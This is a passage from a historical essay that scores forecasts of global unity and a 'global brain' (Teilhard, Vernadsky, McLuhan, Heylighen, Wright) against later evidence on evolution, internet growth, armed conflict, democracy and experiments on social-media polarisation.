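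Teilhard's conditions also make his forecast hard to score, because if unity never comes, a follower can say that people lacked faith. The fair course is to score his firm predictions and note that he hedged elsewhere.

### The forecasts

Teilhard set no dates. In 1948 he called it a "perilous and fruitless task" to predict the stages of unification or how long it would take, and the 1947 essay's only figure is an estimate that the final centring of humanity on itself may need several million years. His forecasts can therefore be judged only on direction, unity and benevolence. Several of the boldest are in *Some Reflections on the Spiritual Repercussions of the Atom Bomb*, which he published in September 1946, two months after the American nuclear tests at Bikini.

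| Expectation | Claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will revolutionise research (1947) | Direction | Right |
| People will learn to manipulate genes and control heredity (1946) | Direction | Largely right |
| People will abolish or domesticate all other animals and even plants (1947) | Direction | Partly right |
| Research will become humanity's principal function (1947) | Direction | Strong growth, far short of the claim |
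| Machines will put ever more people out of work (1947) | Direction | Wrong |
| The two great blocs will coalesce (1947) | Unity | Wrong |
| Nuclear weapons will make all armed conflict impossible (1946) | Unity | Wrong |
| Lasting peace is certain (1947) | Unity | No date, so no score |
| Telepathy may become normal (1947) | Unity | Has not happened |
| Sympathy may spread through the whole of humanity (1947) | Benevolence | Too vague to score |
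| Beyond a certain level, technical progress brings moral progress with it (1948) | Benevolence | Too vague to score |

Some of Teilhard's forecasts were right. Newspapers had described the first large electronic computer only in 1946, and few people then expected such machines to do more than arithmetic. Vidal observes that Teilhard discussed computers and communication networks in the same passage but did not connect them, and so narrowly missed predicting the internet. Teilhard made his prediction about heredity seven years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, though Haldane and others had made similar predictions in the 1920s. As for other species, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only about 4 per cent of the weight of all mammals on Earth, and that livestock and people make up most of the rest. People have had less success domesticating insects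 and bacteria.

Vidal disagrees with Teilhard about research. The world had 8.8 million full-time researchers in 2018, many more than the hundreds of thousands Teilhard counted, but still only 0.11 per cent of the population. Vidal suspects that Teilhard had a professional bias. Teilhard was also wrong about unemployment over the following eighty years. He thought it a "biological absurdity" to put the unemployed back into industry, but industry and services took on billions of workers, and roughly one in twenty of the world's workforce is now looking for a job.

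Population growth has not continued as Teilhard's argument requires. He saw the population growing "in almost geometrical progression", and Vidal agrees that it was. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has since fallen below 1 per cent. United Nations projections show the total levelling off later this century. If it does, people will still be crowded, but the pressure that Teilhard expected to unite them into one mind will stop increasing.

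The atom bomb essay gave two reasons why war would disappear. Nuclear weapons would make fighting too destructive, and scientific research would give people something better to conquer. The first reason has some force. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. But Teilhard wrote that all armed conflict would become impossible, and the Korean War began less than four years later. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. The second reason fared worse, because governments have employed many of their best scientists to design weapons.

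Korea also counts against Teilhard's claim that every war merely ties the nations into "a more inextricable knot". The armistice of 1953 left a border that hardly anyone can cross. The two Cold War blocs did not merge either. The Soviet bloc broke up in 1991, and several of its members joined Western institutions, but Russia did not. The United Nations had 55 members when Teilhard published his forecast and has 193 today.

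Vidal concludes that the vision "has already turned out to be mostly correct", but he is generous to it in three places. Teilhard was certain of "growing unanimity", and Vidal grants that he was right because the world has become far more globalised since 1947. But people can trade with each other and watch the same films without agreeing about anything important, and the world is much more connected than it is unanimous. Vidal also says that telepathy has become general and normal through the internet. But Teilhard already included radio and television in his noosphere, which the internet improves on, and he mentioned telepathy as something further, a direct communication between brains. Finally, Vidal treats the long decline of violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker described in 2011 as a sign that the planet is growing a "heart". The record number of armed conflicts in 2025 makes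 that harder to defend, although a count of wars and a rate of killing measure different things.

Vidal's research had funding from a foundation's Human Energy Project, but he criticizes Teilhard. He calls Teilhard's theory of evolution outdated and accuses him of abusing logic when he challenges doubters to produce a better theory or accept his. He also objects to the passage in which a "vast totalitarian mechanism" releases spiritual energy. The French word can mean simply "total", but Vidal finds the language careless so soon after the war. He reports a charge by the scholar John Slattery that Teilhard supported racist eugenics, though other specialists dispute it.

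In his 1945 essay, Teilhard divides humanity into those who believe in progress and those who only want to be comfortable. He predicts that the believers will "constitute the human race" tomorrow, through biological predominance rather than violence, and calls the others "cast-offs". If he meant that believers in progress would have more children, he was probably wrong, since educated people in most countries have had smaller families than their neighbours. Either way, the benevolent outcome he predicts for the human race excludes many of its members. He also promises less comfort than most prophets, calling the hope of abolishing suffering on Earth "forlorn" and describing true peace as a sublimated form of war.

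### Vernadsky's geological force

Vernadsky was a materialist, and his noosphere had no Omega. He came from the cosmist movement, which Times Higher Education's *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia* describes as an attempt to find a rational moral order when religion was losing its hold. *The Noospheric Concept of Evolution, Globalization and Big History* quotes him calling the noosphere "neither a mystery nor faith creation, but empirical generalization". He saw it as the latest stage in the history of the Earth's surface, in which human thought and labour alter the planet's chemistry as volcanoes and plants had done before.

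Vernadsky set out his idea of the noosphere in *Biosphere and Noosphere*, which *American Scientist* published in early 1945, at about the time he died. He wrote that mankind was becoming "a mighty and ever-growing geological force". People had mapped and settled the whole planet within living memory, and he thought they would probably leave it for space, but he did not expect their minds to merge.

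Vernadsky's forecast of growing human influence on the Earth was one of the best of its period at predicting the direction of change. According to a figure Vidal cites, people now move more rock and soil each year than rivers and all other natural processes do. They have also raised the carbon dioxide in the air by more than a third since Vernadsky wrote. Geologists voted in 2024 against naming a new epoch, the Anthropocene, after human influence, but they disagreed about definitions and dates, not about whether the influence exists.

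Vernadsky ended the article by assuring readers that they could face the future with confidence because "our democratic ideals are in tune with the elemental geological processes" and with the law of nature. His hope is easy to understand, since he wrote during the war against Germany and under Stalin, but it is hard to think of a geological process that depends on democracy. From about 1960, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up. In this case human thought guided a geological force without democracy and without much reason.

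Vernadsky qualified his confidence by adding that the future was in human hands. Teilhard also tied democracy to biology, in a later essay that identified the democratic spirit with the "evolutionary sense". The two men held opposite views about God but read their own political hopes into the same natural history, which suggests that those hopes did not come from it.

### Huxley, Simpson and Medawar

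Teilhard's most useful ally was the English biologist Julian Huxley, an atheist and the first head of UNESCO. Huxley had independently concluded that evolution becomes conscious of itself in humans, and he wrote the introduction to the 1959 English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He praised the naturalistic part of the argument but said he could not follow Teilhard's "gallant attempt" to reconcile evolution with the supernatural side of Christianity. His support is evidence that a biologist could accept the direction Teilhard saw in evolution, but not that Omega exists.

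George Gaylord Simpson was a friend of Teilhard's and a better-known palaeontologist. In the 1947 essay, Teilhard called him brilliant and gently mocked his attachment to the individual. Reviewing *The Phenomenon of Man* for Scientific American in 1960, Simpson objected that its conclusions about evolution came from religious premises. Teilhard also believed in *orthogenesis*, the theory that each lineage had to evolve along prescribed lines, such as towards fewer toes and more complicated teeth. Horses were the usual example, but Simpson's work on fossils showed that the horse family had split into many branches. Some kept three toes or grew smaller, and only one survives.

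The zoologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, was much ruder when he reviewed the book in the journal *Mind* in January 1961. He thought most of it was nonsense, and that its author could be excused of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". His serious objection was that Teilhard had told readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", yet used words like energy, tension and force as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. Teilhard's essays do the same. In 1945 he reported that the noosphere's "internal temperature is rising", and with it its "psychic potential", but unlike a physicist he could not say by how many degrees.

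Teilhard's defenders have two replies. According to the foreword to *Heart of Matter*, a later collection, he had planned a second part on religion, but his superiors ordered him to keep strictly to science. That makes the mislabelling more forgivable, though the units are still missing. *The Phenomenon of Teilhard*, an article in *Theological Studies*, argues instead that he misjudged his own method. He called it "hyperphysics", and the theologian Ian Barbour read it as a metaphysics in the tradition of Bergson. Medawar's complaint is much weaker if the work is metaphysics. But Teilhard presented his forecasts as an extension of biology, and a reader who takes them as metaphysics has no particular reason to expect them to come true.

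Vidal takes a third approach and tries to rebuild the law of complexity and consciousness with modern tools. He borrows from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, the principle that a system can cope with a varied environment only if its own responses are varied enough. As surroundings become more complex, he argues, organisms must become better informed or die out. This argument provides a mechanism, but it explains the intelligence of crows better than the success of bacteria, which live in the same complex surroundings as we do.

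### Does evolution have a direction?

In 1948 Teilhard conceded that the Darwinians were "possibly and indeed probably" right that chance and selection explain everything before humans. His critics rarely mention this. In his view, purpose came in only with people, who can plan. The concession removes much of Simpson's objection, but it raises the question of whether evolution had any direction before humans existed.

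The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that it was not. He compared evolution to a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side. The drunk is as likely to step left as right, but the wall stops him on one side only, so in time he will be found farther and farther from it. Life began close to the wall, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live. After n random steps, the average distance from the wall is

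d ≈ 0.8 × √n

which is about 8 steps after 100 and 80 after 10,000. With many lineages, the one that has strayed farthest will be a great deal farther out. So the most complex creature alive can grow more complex for billions of years even if evolution has no preference for complexity at all. The most crowded spot is still beside the wall, and most living things are still bacteria.

Gould's model also explains why lineages often become simpler. Tapeworms have lost their gut, and many cave fish have lost their eyes. The model is still compatible with a real rise in maximum complexity, and a forecaster who knew only the model would have been right to bet that the most complex organism would be more complex in another billion years. But under Gould's model, that rise does not imply a general drive toward complexity.

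Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist and a Christian, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, sonar in bats and dolphins, and intelligence in crows, apes and dolphins. He argued that if the routes are so few, something like human intelligence was very likely to evolve. His examples are stronger for eyes than for minds, because a species able to build a radio has evolved only once. New Zealand was isolated for tens of millions of years and produced no such species.

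Biologists call this repetition *convergence*, meaning that separate lineages come to resemble each other, whereas Teilhard used the word to mean that they join. Crows and apes both evolved intelligence but remain separate lineages. Conway Morris's evidence therefore supports at most a direction toward intelligence, but doesn't show that lineages tend to unite.

The best biological case for unity comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They described several transitions in which things that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger whole and could then reproduce only within it. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. The last transition on their list is the appearance of human societies with language. It is easy to imagine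 the planet as the next, and Vidal interprets Teilhard's "change of order" as this kind of step.

But the book's explanation of how the parts came to cooperate does not apply to humanity as a whole. The cells of a body rarely rebel because nearly all of them have the same genes, having come from one fertilised egg. Groups that kept their members in order also did better than groups that did not, so selection favoured them. Eight billion people are not close relatives, and humanity is not competing with the populations of other planets. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw "no theoretical reason to expect evolutionary lineages to increase in complexity with time". The comparison with a body also implies that individuals could be sacrificed for the whole, as skin cells die by the million, without any choice, for the good of the body. Teilhard instead believed that union would make people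 more themselves, and he gave the example of two lovers, whose union is voluntary.

More recently the mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and their colleagues proposed a general law of increase. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) they measured a system by its *functional information*:

I = −log₂ F

Here F is the fraction of all possible arrangements of the parts that perform a function at least as well as a chosen standard requires. If one RNA molecule in a thousand can bind a certain target, binding it takes about 10 bits of functional information. If only one in a million binds it tightly enough, the figure is about 20 bits. The proposed law is that functional information will increase if many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. The proposal covers minerals and stars as well as life.

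This claim is far more careful than Teilhard's law, since it has a unit of measurement and a stated condition. Its main weaknesses are that nobody can count all the possible arrangements of a cell, and that the answer depends on which function the observer picks. Even if it holds, it doesn't imply that evolution favors minds, let alone kind ones, since a virus that becomes better at infecting people also gains functional information.

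All these arguments suffer from having only one planet to look at. The physicist Brandon Carter used that fact in 1983 to argue that intelligence is probably very rare. He supposed that it requires n improbable steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On nearly all planets the steps never happen. On the few where they all do, they fall at random moments within the habitable period T and divide it into n + 1 gaps of the same average length. The last gap is the time remaining after intelligence appears:

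time remaining ≈ T / (n + 1)

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has about a billion left, n is four or five. On this view, humans evolved by extraordinary luck, and the long evolution that led to them doesn't show where life tends to go, because only lineages that produced observers can look back on their history.

In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this picture in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that the supposedly improbable steps may have happened fairly quickly once conditions on the planet allowed them. Large animals, for example, need a lot of oxygen, and for most of the Earth's history the air did not contain enough. Some steps may look unique only because the first lineage to take them crowded out later ones, or because other lineages took them and died out. If so, humans evolved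 roughly when conditions allowed, and creatures like them may be common on planets with a similar history.

That would support the idea that life tends toward intelligence, though it places the cause in oceans and air rather than in any urge within matter. Mills and his colleagues have proposed a rival explanation but have not yet proved it. Astronomers could help test it by finding out how often distant planets develop oxygen-rich air. Teilhard expected no such help, because he thought that life was probably confined to a few rare planets and that contact with another thinking planet was "infinitely improbable".

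## Global village and global brain, 1962 to 2026

Teilhard's noosphere became a forecast about electronic networks largely through Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English and a Catholic convert. Teilhard had called the discovery of radio waves a "prodigious biological event" because it made each person present everywhere on Earth at once. *The Humanities in the Electronic Age* (McLuhan, 1961) gave him lasting credit for having "correctly defined the major change of our age", whatever the weaknesses of his work. *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (McLuhan, 1962) quoted the passage on radio and drew a darker conclusion from it. McLuhan wrote that the world had become "an electronic brain" and that people who failed to notice would enter a phase of "panic terrors" suited to a small world of tribal drums.

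### McLuhan's quarrelsome village

McLuhan held that a medium changes people by altering which senses they use, whatever its content. In his account, people who could only speak and listen lived in close tribes. The alphabet and the printing press let them read alone, which made them detached individuals. Radio, television and computers would undo this by involving everyone in everyone else's affairs, and the world would become a "global village". He offered no way to measure the balance of the senses, so nobody can check whether media change people by altering it.

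People often remember the global village as a friendly place, and McLuhan gave them some reason to. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he wrote that the computer promised a "Pentecostal condition of universal understanding and unity". Machines would translate any language instantly, and people might then do without language altogether. He also professed faith in "the ultimate harmony of all being". But when an interviewer for Playboy (1969) pressed him, he said that tranquillity was not a hallmark of the global village, and that he expected "conflict and discord as well as love and harmony". Later in the interview, he said that computers could create a "perpetuity of collective harmony and peace". These remarks are consistent with almost any outcome, so he gets no score on unity.

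He made other predictions in the interview that are easier to check. He said that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles would disappear like the dinosaurs, that antigravity machines would soon replace the car, and that political democracy was finished. New York has more people now than it had then, and the number of democracies rose for several decades after 1969. He also said that the United States was doomed to break up into regional and racial "ministates", part of a trend he saw among the Scots, the Basques, the Flemings and the Quebecois. The United Nations has gained 67 members since 1969, but this is weak evidence for his forecast because most of them came from the end of colonial rule and the collapse of communist federations. None of his four examples has seceded, though Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting to leave Canada in 1995.

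McLuhan was largely right about computer translation. An official American review in 1966 was so discouraging that most funding for it ended, but phones now translate speech between dozens of languages in seconds. The wordless "world consciousness" he thought would follow has not appeared.

McLuhan's explanation of violence has held up better than most of his forecasts. He argued that new media take away people's sense of who they are, and that people fight to find a new one. Unlike Tesla, who gave only a reason why connection should bring peace, McLuhan explained why it might bring war. He still thought computers could keep the peace by adjusting what whole populations watched, for example by giving Venezuelans more television after radio had stirred them up. He did not say who would make these adjustments, and he conceded that they might amount to brainwashing. He told Playboy that he had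 "nothing but distaste" for the process of change he was describing.

### Ten billion people

The British writer Peter Russell named the global brain in a book from the early 1980s. He noticed that a simple cell contains very roughly ten billion atoms, and that the human cortex contains about as many nerve cells. He suggested that a new level of organisation needs about that many units, and the human population was heading towards ten billion. The United Nations projects that it will reach that number in about 2060.

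Two rough coincidences are weak evidence for a law. Biologists have since counted about twice as many nerve cells in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale as in ours, and there are perhaps twenty quadrillion ants, so how the units are connected must matter at least as much as how many there are. Russell partly agreed. He thought the network could match the brain's complexity by 2000 but would become a healthy mind only if people outgrew their selfishness, for which he recommended meditation. Otherwise, he thought, humanity might turn out to be more like a cancer on the planet. His date can't be scored because he gave no unit of complexity, and a lack of unity wouldn't prove him wrong because he made that part of the forecast conditional on people becoming less selfish.

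*The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), by the Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin, gave a more careful account of evolution as a series of *metasystem transitions*, in which several systems of the same kind come under a new level of control. In a simple reflex, one nerve path joins a sensor to a muscle. When a network of nerves begins to coordinate many such paths, the animal has complex reflexes. Learning is control over the connections in that network, and thought is control over learned associations. Turchin expected human beings to be integrated in turn into a "super-being".

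This account at least identifies what to look for, which is a new level of control. It leaves open whether the parts being controlled will like it. Turchin knew that a single level of control over many people can be a misfortune. He was a dissident who chaired the Moscow group of Amnesty International, and he had to leave the Soviet Union the year the book came out in English.

Gregory Stock, an American biophysicist, argued in *Metaman* (1993) that the superorganism already existed and consisted of people, machines, crops and trade. Like Tesla's remark that the Earth was already a brain, this claim is hard to test, because if humanity counted as one organism in 1993 despite its wars, later wars can't be evidence against it.

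### Cyberspace and the One Machine

In the 1990s the idea reached people who were building and promoting the internet. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, admired Teilhard and thought that evolution had been working toward a collective mind. His *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that people there had reason to fear. It promised a "civilization of the Mind" that he hoped would be more humane than the world that governments had made.

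Barlow was partly expressing a wish, but his claim about enforcement was factual, and it was wrong. China's government filters what its citizens can read, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Barlow had assumed that a network without a centre would give governments no point of control, but they can act on the cables that cross their borders and on internet companies' offices and bank accounts.

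In a 2005 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, predicted that by 2015 desktop operating systems would be largely irrelevant and the web would be the only system worth writing programs for. In 2015 most office workers still used Windows, and many programmers were writing apps for two operating systems that had not existed when he wrote the essay. In a 2007 talk he described all the world's connected computers as "One Machine", estimated that its processing power was about that of one human brain, and predicted that by 2040 it would exceed that of all humanity. That date is still ahead, but the comparison treats transistors and links as if they were brain cells and synapses, and nobody knows how to convert between them.

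Kelly makes a more modest claim about benevolence than most. He argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology does nearly as much harm as good, but that a very small surplus of good compounds over the centuries. The arithmetic is sound, since a quantity growing at 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years. But good and harm have no units, so a surplus of 1 per cent is far too small to detect, and a deficit of 1 per cent would also compound.

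### A web that learns

In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read made clear how a network would learn, think or discover anything. He and his colleague Johan Bollen set out to supply a mechanism, and their proposal is the most concrete in the tradition.

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) began with Hebb's rule, which says that nerve cells that are active together become more strongly connected. At the time, authors added all web links by hand, and no author could know more than a tiny part of the web. Heylighen and Bollen wanted links to grow stronger when many readers followed them and weaker when few did. If readers often went from page A to B to C, the system would also suggest a shortcut from A to C and a link back from B to A. Only suggested links that readers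 used would survive. Each step uses only local information, but repeated steps could join pages that started far apart.

Bollen and Heylighen (1996) built a small version of this in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* and tested it on networks of English nouns that several thousand people browsed over the internet. The words began with random connections, and the readers' choices gradually arranged them by meaning. Their *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* describes a further system in which each page listed its links with the strongest first.

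For thinking, they proposed *spreading activation*. A search starts by activating the pages that match the question, and the activation then flows along the links:

activation of a page = sum of (activation of each page linking to it × strength of that link)

Their example is a person whose dog keeps licking the mirror. Suppose "dog" and "mirror" each start with an activation of 1. "Dog" passes 0.6 to "animal", and "mirror" passes 0.5 to "glass". An article about animals that like to touch glass has a link of 0.5 from "animal" and 0.4 from "glass", so it receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. An article on animals in general, linked only to "animal", also at 0.5, receives 0.3. The search therefore ranks the right article first, even though that article contains neither "dog" nor "mirror".

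They also imagined a web that would find gaps in its own knowledge and ask experts to fill them, and a neural implant that would show its owner the answer when they simply thought about the dog. Users' brains would become nodes in a "brain of brains".

Heylighen and Bollen were much more cautious about unity. They observed that people in a society are far less integrated than the cells of a body, and that a super-brain would also have to reconcile its users' goals and values. Their best argument for optimism was that people who share knowledge still have it, unlike people who share land, so they have less reason to fight over it. They acknowledged exceptions for patents, copyright and any information that controls access to something scarce. Unlike most forecasters in this history, they declined to predict beyond their evidence, and thought it "impossible to make predictions at this stage"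 about whether a common ethical and political system would emerge.

### What engineers built instead

Google, founded two years later, succeeded with a different method. PageRank, its original ranking formula, scores a page by the pages that link to it:

score of A = (1 − d)/N + d × sum of (score of each page linking to A ÷ number of links on that page)

N is the number of pages and d is usually set at 0.85. The formula uses the links authors have made, not the paths readers take. Google later added data on what people click, and shops such as Amazon began to recommend things that customers had bought together, which is quite close to Hebb's rule. The principle of learning from use was right, but the links on web pages did not rearrange themselves. Instead, a few companies keep the learned associations on their private computers and use them to decide what each person sees next.

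Funding explains much of the difference. Heylighen and Bollen expected very many users to pay very small sums for knowledge. Advertisers paid instead, and they pay for attention. In the 1996 design, a link survives if readers find it useful, whereas a commercial feed may promote whatever keeps them looking, including quarrels. YouTube's head of product said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70 per cent of viewing time. The writer Erik Davis had already observed in his 2008 Techgnosis essay *The Omega Network* that what Teilhard saw as communion looked from closer up like "the evaporation of privacy".

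Heylighen and Bollen's 1996 forecast got the direction right. Chatbots now handle vague and badly worded questions much as the two had hoped, and they learned to do so from text that millions of people had put online. But the learning happens inside a trained model rather than among the web pages themselves, and few of the people who wrote the text meant to contribute to it.

Heylighen's later forecasts went further. In *The Global Superorganism*, he predicted that the web would sense, decide and act, and that people would eventually connect their brains to it directly. In *Return to Eden?* (2015), he argued that the global brain would probably become all-knowing, ever-present, all-powerful and benevolent, in a practical sense of each word, within a few decades. Read generously, that deadline is about 2050. By benevolent he meant that it would aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest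 number. People can already get help with most questions almost anywhere there is a signal, so there has been progress toward the first two attributes. His argument for benevolence is weaker, because the systems people use pursue the aims their owners give them. He also warned of failures that cascade through networks and of "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and both warnings look sound.

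### Wright and the games people play

The American journalist Robert Wright made the strongest argument for unity in *Nonzero* (2000). He argued that new technology, above all in transport and communication, keeps creating *non-zero-sum* situations, in which both sides can gain or both can lose, rather than one gaining at the other's expense. In his account, societies that organise to exploit these situations grow richer and stronger, and others copy them or fall under their rule. Bands therefore became chiefdoms, chiefdoms became states, and he expected states to move toward some form of world governance.

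Wright's best evidence is the Americas. People there had almost no contact with Eurasia for well over ten thousand years, yet both populations developed farming, cities, kings, taxes and writing. Historians rarely get anything so close to a repeated experiment. Wright also has a mechanism, selection among societies, which Teilhard lacked. He does not claim that each step was peaceful, since people often cooperated out of fear of a common enemy, and he accepts that a catastrophe could end the process.

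The gap in the argument is between needing other people and wishing them well. Wright's often-quoted remark that he would rather not bomb the Japanese because they built his minivan is a reason for restraint, and it would disappear if someone else built a cheaper minivan. Nor does a chance of mutual gain guarantee that anyone takes it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are what "you" receive:

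| | The other cooperates | The other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You betray | 5 | 1 |

Both players do better if both cooperate (3 each) than if both betray (1 each). But each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so two sensible players who play only once will both betray and get 1 each.

Repetition can rescue them. Let p be the chance that there will be another round, and suppose that a single betrayal destroys trust for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − p) on average. Betraying now is worth 5, plus p/(1 − p) for the distrustful rounds that follow. Cooperation therefore pays if

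3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/2

More contact usually means a better chance of meeting again, so this supports Wright. It also shows that his argument depends on players who expect a future together and who can see and punish betrayal. A shared interest may achieve little when one country can gain by leaving the effort to the others. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. All of them also have an interest in a stable climate, yet the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1995. The ozone problem was much easier to solve, in large part because substitutes for the harmful chemicals were cheap and came from a handful of companies.

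Countries can also use dependence as a weapon. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. Many European politicians had thought the trade would make war less likely, and the Russian government may have thought it would make Europe slow to respond. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then cut off most of the gas.

### Thirty years of connection

The mid-1990s are a good starting point for a test because the web was new and forecasts about it were at their most confident. Heylighen and Bollen put the web's reach at "dozens of millions of people". The conflict figures below come from the programme at Uppsala University, and the latest internet figure comes from ITU. The trade series, which adds exports and imports together, comes from the World Bank. The democracy ratings come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on several thousand country experts.

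| Measure | Mid-1990s | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using the internet | under 1% (1995) | 76% (2026) |
| Trade as a share of world output | about 43% (1995) | about 57% (2024) |
| Armed conflicts involving a state | about 40 (1995) | 65 (2025) |
| Democracy in the average country | level of 1996 | about the same (2024) |

The growth in internet use, shown in the first row, is one of the fastest changes in history, but it is uneven. ITU finds that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. Trade grew quickly until 2008 and has roughly kept pace with output since. Both measures are evidence about direction. Conflict and democracy, which are evidence about unity, have not improved.

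V-Dem's 2025 report found that the average level of democracy across countries in 2024 was back to its 1996 level. Weighted by population, the average was back to its 1985 level, because democracy has declined in some very populous countries, including India. Autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in two decades.

The number of conflicts is an imperfect measure, since one country can contain several. Rustad (2026), in the Peace Research Institute Oslo report *Conflict Trends*, counts five civil conflicts in Myanmar alone and finds that the 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in 35 countries. But deaths also rose. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, and Uppsala University ranks it as the second-worst year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 deaths for 2024. About 153,000 of the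 people killed in 2025 died in battles involving a state, and Rustad reports that the past five years had more such deaths than the previous twenty combined.

Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), updated in October 2026, gives a total of 4.2 million deaths from 1989 to 2025. That averages about 114,000 a year, less than half the 2025 toll. The figures leave out deaths from hunger and disease, which can far outnumber deaths from weapons.

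The world is far less violent than it was in 1943. War killed about 3 in every 100,000 people in 2025, whereas the Second World War killed something like 500 in every 100,000 each year, counting famine. But the death rate fell before the internet was built, so the internet did not cause the fall.

The choice of years matters too. The number of conflicts fell after the early 1990s and was only a little above thirty for much of the 2000s. Someone testing Wright's forecast in 2005 would have seen more internet users, more trade, more democracy and fewer wars, and might have concluded that he was right. Internet use kept rising after that, but the other trends stopped or reversed. A quantity that only rises will seem to go with either peace or war, depending on the decade examined.

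Some wars fit poorly with the old theory that people fight because distance keeps them ignorant of each other. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 battle deaths in 2025, about 62 per cent of the world's total. Most people in both countries are online, many Ukrainians speak Russian, and millions of families have relatives on the other side. In Sudan, where gunmen massacred civilians in the city of El Fasher, far fewer people use the internet, so neither a high level of connection nor a low one seems to have offered much protection.

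### Experiments on exposure

Researchers cannot use world totals to separate the effect of networks from the effects of other changes after 1995, such as the rise of China or the American invasion of Iraq. They can isolate this effect better by studying individuals and randomly choosing who gets a different experience online.

The sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues tested Tesla's idea in a 2018 experiment. They surveyed 1,652 American Twitter users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, then paid a random group of them 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and commentators on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they had followed it. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too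 little to rule out chance. The messages came from prominent partisans, though, and messages from reasonable neighbours might have had a different effect.

Around the American election of 2020, Meta let outside academics run a larger set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. About 23,000 people took part, and the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how much people disliked the other party. In another, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one. People spent less time on the sites, but polarisation again did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ordinary feed used for comparison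 contained less of it than usual.

Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave the site for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. The researchers expected this to improve feelings between ethnic groups. Instead, the people who left thought worse of the other groups than those who stayed did, apparently because many who lived among their own group had little contact with the others except online. This gives a little support to the hopeful forecasts.

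In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment with about 1,250 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts down some people's feeds and up others'. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount. The groups differed only in how their feeds were ranked, so the ranking accounted for the result.

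These experiments lasted between a week and three months, and they changed social media only for the participants, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. If social media has changed how parties campaign or what editors print, it has affected both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect. Comparisons between countries help a little. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much more warmly people in twelve rich democracies felt toward their own party than toward others over four decades. The gap widened in six countries, most of all in the United States, and narrowed in the other six, although internet use rose sharply in all twelve. In an earlier study, they found that polarisation in America had grown fastest among the old, who used the internet least. Social networks may still have worsened polarisation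 in America, but they cannot be the whole explanation, and they do not have the same effect in every country.

Barlow and Wright expected cooperation to increase with connection. Over thirty years, connection increased about a hundredfold, but the broadest measures of cooperation between and within states did not improve. This does not show why the forecast failed or prove that networks cause conflict. A defender may still reply, as with Tesla's forecast, that there would have been more wars without the networks, but that is a different claim from the one people made in 1996.

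## Extropians and the physics of immortality, 1988 to 2003

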